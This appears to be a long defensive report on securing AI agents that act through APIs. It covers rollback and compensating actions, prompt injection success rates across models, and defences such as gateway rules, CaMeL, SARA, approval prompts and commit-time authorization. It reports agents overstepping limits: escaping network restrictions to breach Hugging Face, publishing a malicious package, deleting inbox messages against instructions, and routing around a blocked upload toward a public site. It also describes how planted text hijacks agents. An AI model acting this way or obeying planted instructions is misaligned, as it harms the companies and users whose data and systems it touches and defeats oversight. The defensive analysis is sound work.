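To process an order, the wholesaler's agent might charge the customer €80 through a payment service, create a delivery ticket in Jira and send a confirmation by email. If Jira rejects the ticket because a required field is missing, the customer has still been charged. No database can roll back all three services, so the agent can only make a further change that offsets the first, known as a compensating action, which here would be a refund.

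After a refund, the customer's statement still shows both the payment and the refund, and the money may take days to return. If the charge overdrew the account, the customer may owe a bank fee that the refund doesn't cover. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The refund is also a write that can time out, so it too needs protection against being repeated. After a double charge, the agent must refund one payment and leave the other, and a mix-up could refund both.

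Other effects are harder to offset. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a holiday. It can get its money back for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall the confirmation email. Their software, also called Atomix, treats these effects differently:

| Effect | When Atomix carries it out | If a later step fails |
|---|---|---|
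| A change to a local file | After the whole task has succeeded | Discards the change |
| A flight or hotel booking | Immediately | Cancels the booking, possibly for a fee |
| An email or bank transfer | After the whole task has succeeded | Never sends it |

Atomix cancels bookings in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. It flags anything it couldn't undo, such as a cancellation fee, for a person to deal with. However, other people can see a booking before Atomix cancels it. If the booking took a hotel's last room, someone else may already have been turned away, and the cancellation doesn't undo that.

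To test Atomix, the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in tasks from τ-bench, the benchmark with a simulated shop. With Atomix, GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Most other recovery methods managed 7% or less, but one that restores a saved state and replays the later steps did practically as well as Atomix, completing 16 of 30. Atomix's advantage is clearer for actions that no one can undo. In a separate test, it held back all 500 emails that the agent should not have sent and released all 500 valid ones. This depends on a developer marking email as irreversible, because Atomix immediately sends any message marked as reversible.

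Some systems, such as SagaLLM, let the model choose the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for this, since a model can make up an operation or choose the wrong one. The criticism doesn't need much evidence, because a wrong compensating action adds a second error to the one that made recovery necessary. Developers can instead specify the compensating action for each tool in advance, for example that a refund offsets a charge.

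The harness also needs to record what the agent did, including the identifier of each charge, ticket and message. Otherwise, someone who discovers the next day that the agent used an incorrect price list can't find all the orders to correct. Few systems in the research literature offer this kind of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, examined 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27.

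## Why attackers go after these APIs, and by which routes

The wholesaler's agent can read the customer database, update Jira tickets, publish posts in WordPress and charge customers through a payment service. Someone who takes control of the agent, or steals its credentials, can do all of this without breaking into any of the four systems. The requests look legitimate because they include a valid credential and the operations are permitted.

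According to Wallarm's *API ThreatStats™ Report 2026* (2026), an attacker could exploit 97% of the API flaws published in 2025 with a single request, so a defence that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests may react too late. Some attackers don't need to send an API request themselves, because an agent that reads a company's tickets or email takes in text from anyone who writes to the company.

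Attackers have four main routes:

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | Somewhere to write, such as a ticket, an email or a web page | Use of the agent's tools and permissions while it follows the text | The model, which treats data as instructions |
| A malicious or flawed tool server | A user who installs the server, or a bug in one already in use | The data the agent sends to the server and the credentials the server holds | The server, or the company's vetting of it |
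| A stolen credential | A copy of a key or token | Everything the credential permits until someone revokes it | The program or person that stored it |
| An exposed endpoint | The address, and a missing or faulty check behind it | Whatever the program at that address may do | Authentication or access control |

Only the first route requires the attacker to mislead the model. An attacker can combine routes, for example by planting text that makes an agent reveal a token and then using the token directly. Even if someone fixes the agent, the attacker can keep using the token until it is revoked.

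### Content that the agent reads

Attackers have begun to plant instructions for agents on ordinary web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches for such instructions, one by Google in an archive that gains two to three billion pages a month and the other by the security company Forcepoint. Some of the instructions were pranks meant to change an agent's tone, but others were meant to make an agent delete files, hand over API keys or send a payment through PayPal.

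Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. The article mentions no confirmed losses from these attempts. Forcepoint says the danger grows with the agent's permissions, since an agent that only summarises pages can do little harm.

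#### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent lacks any one of these, an attacker can't use planted text to steal private data through it.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, involved all three. OrcaRouter (2026), which sells a gateway for AI models, says the assistant read an email from an outsider, gathered material from the user's mail, files and chats, and sent it out in the address of an image that loaded automatically. The user didn't have to click on anything. Aim Security found the flaw through research, and Microsoft said that no customers had been victims, although OrcaRouter's press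 release presents it as a theft by real attackers.

An email tool is an obvious way for data to leak, but comments that customers can read, web addresses that the agent fetches and public blog posts also work and are easier to overlook. At a support desk, a single ticket tool can supply the whole trifecta, because it lets the agent read outsiders' messages and internal tickets and write replies that outsiders see. In the Now Assist demonstration, the data leaked through the attacker's own ticket, and in the Supabase one it leaked through a support message.

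The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but an agent can do other damage when some of them are missing. If the wholesaler's agent can delete orders, a planted instruction could get it to delete them even if it has no access to secrets and no way to contact the attacker. Removing the agent's ability to send data out therefore protects confidential data but doesn't stop the agent from deleting records.

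### How often indirect prompt injection succeeds

Success rates vary with the model, the setting, the quality of the attacks and the number of attempts, so a percentage means little without the number of attempts.

Many of the published figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people try to break AI models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one of these contests with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments. The contest tested indirect prompt injection, which NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation took part, also calls "agent hijacking". *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model withstood them all. Participants tried to hijack the agent without the user noticing. This is a realistic goal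 because a user who gets a normal answer has little reason to check what else the agent did.

Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests in its own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report newer figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests.

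| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
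| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The first five results date from July and the other four from the tracker's launch around the start of December. The tracker lists version 2.0 of the benchmark, so small differences between the two groups aren't meaningful. Within the newer group, the gap between the best and worst models is very large. A company that replaces Gemini 4 Argon with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to save money would get an agent that almost any persistent attacker can hijack, unless other controls stop the attack. Nvidia, which makes Nemotron, helped Gray Swan develop 12 of its benchmarks, but the partnership evidently didn't protect Nvidia from a bad result.

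Vendors' claims about these tests need checking against each other. PromptArmor, which sells protection against prompt injection, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% figure for the same model contradicts this, though PromptArmor may have written the claim before Gray Swan published.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack them by rewarding successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, meaning 2.87% succeeded.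 TechRepublic cautions that these percentages are not the probability of a breach at a real company.

#### The same model can be safe in one setting and weak in another

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports, citing Anthropic's system card. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that uses a browser agent to work in its ticket system therefore can't rely on a coding test to judge its risk.

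Safeguards outside the model also make attacks less likely to succeed. In coding tests with an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to what it observes, Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03% of single attempts, and Anthropic's safeguards reduced this to 2.09% (VentureBeat). For a browser agent using the older Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. Developers who call the same model from their own harness may not have these safeguards.

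The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is a great improvement, but the title goes too far. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The tests also covered Anthropic's own software, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never solve prompt injection completely.

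### Why a low rate per attempt can still matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance is about 18% for 100 attempts and 86% for 1,000. Filing a support ticket takes almost no money or effort, so an attacker can make many attempts.

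Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for three numbers of attempts, and the formula overestimates the last one badly:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If ten attempts on a task have failed, the task is probably hard, and the next ninety will often fail too. Attempts may also resemble each other. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack, and reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack.

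The attacker's skill probably matters as well. In a Gray Swan contest in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The contest covered many kinds of harmful behaviour, not only prompt injection, and some participants may have given up early.

Dependence between attempts protects a single company more than it protects companies in general. Suppose an attacker sends one planted ticket to each of 100 companies, and the average chance of success is 1%. The expected number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. A low success rate can therefore be enough for an attacker who doesn't care whose customer data they get. The companies where the attack fails could notice it and warn others, but only if they look for it.

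Anthropic doesn't think a low rate solves the problem either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the company's rate of about 1% against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

### Malicious and flawed tool servers

An MCP server receives all the data that an agent sends to its tools, and it often holds the credential for the service behind them. A malicious server can therefore steal data even when the model works correctly. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that `postmark-mcp`, an unofficial server for sending email, had started copying every message to an outside address. Earlier versions were harmless, so a company that installed one of them and checked the server only then would have missed the change.

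Such a server can also mislead the model by putting instructions in a tool's description or results. The server may then gain access to data that the agent would otherwise have sent only to other servers.

Honest developers also write flawed servers, like the three database servers that Akamai examined. A more contested case is how harnesses start local MCP servers, which they do by running a command from their configuration. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, researchers at OX Security found online applications that let users supply this command. A user could then run any program on the application's machine, even if no MCP server started.

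The researchers say that they ran commands on six live services of real companies and that their reports led to ten catalogue entries for critical or high-severity flaws. They blame Anthropic's original MCP software and estimate that 200,000 servers are at risk. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and not a valid vulnerability, because a user has to approve the change to the configuration.

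Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a developer's laptop, where the developer could run the same command without MCP, but not for an online application, where a stranger supplies a command that runs on somebody else's machine. The developers of those applications made the mistake, but ten entries suggest that the MCP software made it easy to make. OX Security's figure of 200,000 counts possible exposure, and the researchers demonstrated control of far fewer.

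### Stolen credentials and the Salesloft Drift case

Someone who has an agent's token can call the service without the agent, so the harness's checks don't apply and the model's resistance to prompt injection offers no protection. The best-documented theft of such tokens happened in August 2025 and affected hundreds of companies.

Drift is a chat program for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep sales records and support cases, so Drift's systems held OAuth tokens for those customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft published the results of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens.

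According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the intruder used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were genuine and belonged to an application that the customers had approved. The intruder deleted the export jobs afterwards, but the logs remained.

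On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Google then found that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen, and estimated that the thefts might affect more than 700 organisations.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, was one of the victims and published its own account. The intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted logs, keys or passwords into those cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it had seen no sign of misuse.

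The attack didn't require prompt injection. One supplier held the tokens of hundreds of customers, and each token gave access to far more records than a single chat needed. An MCP server that stores many users' tokens is the same kind of target. The credential surveys show that many servers have yet to move from shared keys to OAuth, but that move wouldn't have helped here, because the intruder stole OAuth tokens.

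#### Confirmed cases in 2026

In May and June, two waves of self-spreading malware infected hundreds of software packages, according to SC Media's summary of a review by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The first wave reached more than 170 packages and compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, from which the attackers stole a limited number of credentials. The malware also used configuration files for coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor so that it could run again later.

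In two other incidents, AI agents were the intruders. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using exposed credentials and flaws in its applications. They ran code on 41 production machines and reached private repositories. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to enter a security company's infrastructure.

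These agents entered other companies' systems while pursuing the goal of a test, not because they were following text an attacker had planted. The credentials they found there worked for them as they would have for a criminal. OWASP's recommendations, including narrowly scoped credentials and isolated networks, apply in both situations.

### Direct attacks on exposed endpoints

An attacker can also call an MCP server or API directly if it is reachable and doesn't authenticate callers. The AI Engine plugin for WordPress and StarTree's database server both had this kind of flaw. Wallarm found that 59% of the API flaws published in 2025 could be exploited without authentication. Its list of the ten main API breaches that year includes an incident involving thousands of exposed MCP servers, in which a path traversal flaw let outsiders reach files outside the folder they were meant to access.

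Attackers now use agents to work faster after they break in. OrcaRouter's press release cites a May 2026 report by the security company Sysdig on an attacker who exploited a flaw in marimo, a programming tool. An AI agent then collected cloud credentials and copied an entire internal PostgreSQL database in under two minutes, far too fast for an employee to read an alert and respond.

Sometimes the flaw is in the tool that the agent calls. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant with two popular agent frameworks and ran nine attacks on both versions. In one attack, a customer obtained another customer's data by changing the reference to a record, because the tool never checked whose record it was. The model only passed on the request, so a better model wouldn't have fixed the flaw. Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses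 came from design and configuration and had little to do with the choice of framework.

### What the industry figures count

Wallarm, Akamai and Salt Security publish statistics on API security and also sell products for it. Their figures are useful as rough indications, but each company counts something different.

Wallarm examined 67,058 security bulletins from 2025 and classed 2,185 flaws as related to AI. Of these, 315 (14%) concerned MCP, and the number of MCP flaws rose by 270% from the second quarter to the third. MCP was only about five weeks old when the year began, so rapid growth was almost inevitable, and part of it probably reflects more researchers looking for flaws. The count also doesn't measure how many attackers used the flaws, and it gives a flaw in a hobby project the same weight as one in a server that thousands of companies run.

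In Akamai's *API Security Impact Study* (2026), 87% of 1,840 security professionals reported at least one API-related incident in the previous 12 months, compared with 76% in 2022. Earlier editions covered fewer countries, so the rise may partly come from the change in participants. The study defines incidents broadly, to include data leaks, exploited coding errors and overloaded APIs.

Akamai also reports that, of the 1,598 people who had any incident, 42% had incidents involving APIs linked to AI. That is about 36% of everyone in the survey. An API that serves a chatbot counts as linked to AI even if the attack had nothing to do with the model. Akamai says that companies find it hard to tell which of their APIs connect to AI applications.

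In Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 49.8% of respondents confirmed or suspected that an agent had done something in the past year that their organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". In its headline, the company leaves out "suspected" and states that half of organisations have had such an incident. The definition is broad enough to cover both a comment on the wrong ticket and a deleted database. Of the respondents who confirmed or suspected an incident, 41.9% said that the agent had changed or deleted data. The published summary doesn't state how many people took part.

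Salt Security also reports that 95.8% of the attack attempts it analysed came from authenticated sources. This and Wallarm's finding that most API flaws require no authentication can both be true, because Wallarm counted published flaws rather than attack attempts. Salt Security adds that these attackers are increasingly rogue agents, but the summary gives no figures to support that, and a person with a stolen token would also appear as an authenticated source.

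### Ordinary insecurity or a new kind of failure

Wallarm argues that AI amplifies existing weaknesses rather than introducing entirely new ones. The evidence supports this for three of the four routes. Companies have known for years how to prevent problems like the theft of Drift's tokens, the open MCP servers and the tool that didn't check whose record it returned. The confirmed thefts described here all involved stolen credentials, malicious software or flawed programs.

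Content that misleads an agent is harder to describe as an ordinary API problem, because the credential is valid, the API works correctly, and the user who started the task has permission for every operation. Parameterised queries protect against SQL injection more reliably than any defence developers have against planted instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

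Counts of flaws can't settle the disagreement, because they tend to miss this kind of failure. When planted text leads an agent to misuse permissions it was legitimately given, there may be no faulty code to catalogue. ServiceNow, for example, called the behaviour in the Now Assist demonstration intended. EchoLeak did receive a catalogue entry, but Wallarm's total probably still understates how often researchers can hijack agents.

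Attackers therefore have a new way to gain control, but the damage still depends on familiar things such as the agent's permissions and what its tokens can access. Companies should probably deal with credentials and access control first, which blocks or weakens three routes and limits the damage from the fourth. But a support agent with perfectly managed credentials could still post a confidential discount in a reply to a customer who planted the right text, if the agent's user is allowed to read the discount and answer the ticket.

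## Checking a request before it takes effect

A company needs to check individual requests to stop an agent from misusing its user's valid permissions. It can also give the agent fewer permissions, which leaves fewer requests to check.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses "excessive agency" for a weakness that lets wrong or manipulated output cause damage, whatever went wrong with the model. It lists three causes, each with its own remedy:

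| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | A tool for summarising email can also send and delete it | Offer only the functions the task needs |
| Too many permissions | An agent that only reads products connects with an account that can delete them | Narrow the account's scopes and roles, and use the individual user's access |
| Too much autonomy | An agent deletes a user's documents without asking | Require approval for high-impact actions |

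OWASP also warns about tools that developers tried out, replaced and forgot to remove. Removing such a tool takes almost no effort. But an agent that handles refunds needs the refund tool and an account that can issue refunds, so the company still has to decide which refunds should go through.

### Where a check can sit

A company can place a check at four points between the model and the effect:

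| Place | Information available there | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation so far | Any call the model makes despite the instruction |
| Harness | The user's request, earlier calls and the exact arguments | Requests from other programs, and later changes in the service |
| Gateway | The caller's identity, the tool and the arguments | Usually the conversation, and requests that take another route |
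| Service | The account and the current state of the record | The user's aim, and what the agent did in other services |

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest check to add, but also the weakest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

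A harness can stop a tool call before it runs. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes one that treats every call as a proposal, which the surrounding application then allows or refuses. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal. This is often useful, but the new approach can be worse than the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A check in the harness blocked the attempt.

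OWASP recommends that the systems behind the tools check every request against fixed rules, without relying on a model to decide what is allowed. The service is the best place for rules about its own records, such as row-level security, because even a request with a stolen token has to pass through it. The service can't check whether a request matches what the user asked for, so the harness has to. A gateway is useful when a company wants the same rules for many agents and can't change the services they use.

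### A refund limit written as a rule

AWS has offered rules on tool calls as a finished product since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A company writes the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions, and a gateway applies them to each call. This rule, adapted from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* with a shortened gateway name, lets Maria issue refunds of up to $500:

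```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "maria" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

Suppose Maria's agent calls the refund tool with order number 12345 and the amount 450. The gateway takes her identity from her token, the action from the tool's name, and the order number and amount from the arguments. It then checks these against all the rules. If any `forbid` rule matches, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise it allows the call only if at least one `permit` rule matches, so it also refuses calls that nobody wrote a rule for.

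In AWS's own version, the text sets a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS also offers to convert rules from plain English into Cedar. Someone should test the converted rules with amounts just below, at and just above the limit.

Even a correct rule checks only one request at a time. If the agent issues ten refunds of $450, each one passes and the company pays $4,500. The rule also doesn't check whether the customer paid $450 for that order or has already received a refund. The payment service has that information, so it should make those checks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises consistent enforcement however a developer builds the agent, but only for actions that go through the gateway. An agent that finds the payment service's key on a developer's machine can call the service directly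 and avoid the rule.

Rules that describe consequences, such as "never delete anything", are harder to apply because someone has to work out which tools delete things. Yan built a gateway in which a language model classifies each MCP tool from its name, description and argument schema. In simulations of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The test also didn't include deliberately misleading descriptions. A company with 30 tools would do better to have an employee classify them once.

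### Keeping untrusted content from choosing actions

The refund rule would treat a refund that Maria requested and one that a planted instruction requested in the same way. Some designs therefore limit how text from outside can influence the agent's calls. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, which uses two models. If the user types "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice", it works roughly like this:

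1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that searches for the report and sends it to Alice.
2. The second model, which has no tools, reads the search results and extracts the values the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks each call against security rules.

In CaMeL, one model writes the program that the agent follows, and a second model reads the search results. An instruction planted in those results can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads them, but it might still make the second model pick the wrong file. CaMeL also suits some tasks badly, because the first model has to plan the work without knowing what the agent will find.

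*When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, an August 2026 paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguishes the content that prompts an action from the authority to carry it out. In the quarterly report example, a search result may supply the report's file number. The agent needs this number to do what the user asked, so using it is legitimate. The same result may also contain an instruction to send a copy to an outside address that the user never mentioned. Both pieces of text influence the agent, but the user's request authorizes only the use of the file number.

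SARA, a research system, sits between the agent and its tools. It first works out from the user's request which effects the user permits and on what. A model then examines each tool result separately from the task and records any action the result proposes, such as sending something to a particular address. SARA then allows a call with an outside effect only if the call fits the user's goal, follows from earlier permitted steps, and has a legitimate source for each argument. An outside address that first appears in a planted request does not become legitimate if it later turns up in a contact list.

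The paper compares several defences on two benchmarks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, travel and office work. AgentDyn has tasks in which the next step depends more on what the agent finds. These results are for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks successful | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 15.8% | 65.0% | 16.1% |
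| Tool Filter, which removes tools the task shouldn't need | 66.7% | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 40.9% | 0.1% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| SARA | 66.7% | 0.1% | 56.0% | 0.2% |

The columns for completed tasks come from runs without attacks, so they show how much each defence reduces the agent's usefulness. CaMeL stops nearly every attack but lowers task completion on AgentDyn by about 40 percentage points, compared with nine for SARA. The drop depends partly on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent completed 71.7% of the AgentDojo tasks under CaMeL and 87.7% without a defence.

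SARA's advantage may be smaller in practice. Its developers ran the comparison, using old and fairly weak models and four standard forms of attack, none of them adapted to SARA. SARA relies on a language model's judgement and could be misled by text written for that purpose. CaMeL separates planning from untrusted text and doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack, so it seems more likely to withstand such attacks. SARA also roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

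The distinction is harder to apply at a support desk. If Maria tells her agent to "deal with this ticket", she is asking it to act on a customer's request, with little indication of which actions she would accept. The paper excludes cases where the user tells the agent to follow whatever the outside content says. Actions are much easier to check against a narrower task, such as "draft a reply to this ticket".

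### Asking a person to approve

An approval prompt usually shows only the next step. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The prompt looks correct because the user expects a file to go to the auditor.

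Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four versions of such prompts on 80 people. The participants decided on 960 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
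| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons explained that the file contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The benefit of this sentence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the share of harmful requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The evidence that more information helps is stronger, although people still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests in the best version. Reviewers at work are probably less alert, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are harmful.

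#### How often people approve without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, Anthropic reports. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. A controlled test provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

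An automatic check in the harness, which uses a model to classify each call, blocked 89% of the same commands. The difference is very large, even allowing that the testers weren't working on their own projects and that Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published these figures when it made the check the default. People caught only six commands that the automatic check missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In a separate test by Apollo Research, the automatic check still missed 7% of artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions, even after improvements.

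Asking users for approval more often can lead them to stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that 80 involved users who had let their agents act without approval prompts. It also found 31 reports in which the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily make supervision less work or improve people's decisions. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. People who reviewed every action by hand blocked about 60% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, but approved most of what the assistant asked for. Some of these approvals may have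 been deliberate, since a traveller might want $12 insurance. But when the assistant asked people in this group to approve a public post announcing that the user was travelling, about half did.

#### Which actions deserve the delay

If the wholesaler's agent makes 200 changes a day and each approval takes 33 seconds, reviewing them all takes nearly two hours. Reviewing ten takes under six minutes and leaves time to read them properly. The company should review changes that are hard to undo, reach people outside the company, give someone more access, or affect many records at once, such as large refunds and bulk price changes. Reviewers can check public pages as drafts before publication. Labels and internal comments can usually go ahead without review, provided they don't trigger anything else.

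Approval prompts should also show whether the company can reverse the change, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. Despite its own results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense if reviewers have time and a description of the consequences, but not if they have already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of the individual requests, although they may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is unsafe. A company could ask an employee to approve a batch of changes at once, but the facts behind the approval may no longer be true by the time the last change goes through.

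### Checking the approval when the change takes effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the approval and stores the change in one indivisible step, so nobody can revoke the approval in between. The approval must still be in force and must cover this exact change. The facts it relied on must still hold, any earlier steps the change depends on must be complete, and that part of the work must not have been cancelled.

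A single approval has to meet all these conditions. Suppose that someone wants to change the status of ticket 42:

| Event | Ticket version | Approval 3, given for version 7 | Approval 4, given for version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager approves the change | 7 | Live and current | Not yet given |
| A colleague edits the ticket | 8 | Live but out of date | Not yet given |
| The manager approves the change again | 8 | Live but out of date | Live and current |
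| The manager revokes approval 4 | 8 | Live but out of date | Revoked |

A badly designed check might test separately whether the change has a live approval and whether any approval names the ticket's current version. Suppose the ticket is at version 8, approval 3 is live but does not cover that version, and approval 4 names version 8 but is not live. The request passes both tests, even though no live approval covers a change to version 8.

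In logical notation, with J for an approval and c for a condition, the faulty check requires

∀c ∃J: J meets c,

meaning that every condition is met by some approval. Commit-time authorization requires

∃J ∀c: J meets c,

meaning that some approval meets every condition. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, enforces this by labelling each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and rejecting mixtures.

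A conditional write wouldn't catch the problem either. It would check that the ticket is still at version 8, and the check would pass because revoking an approval doesn't edit the ticket.

#### Failures in real products

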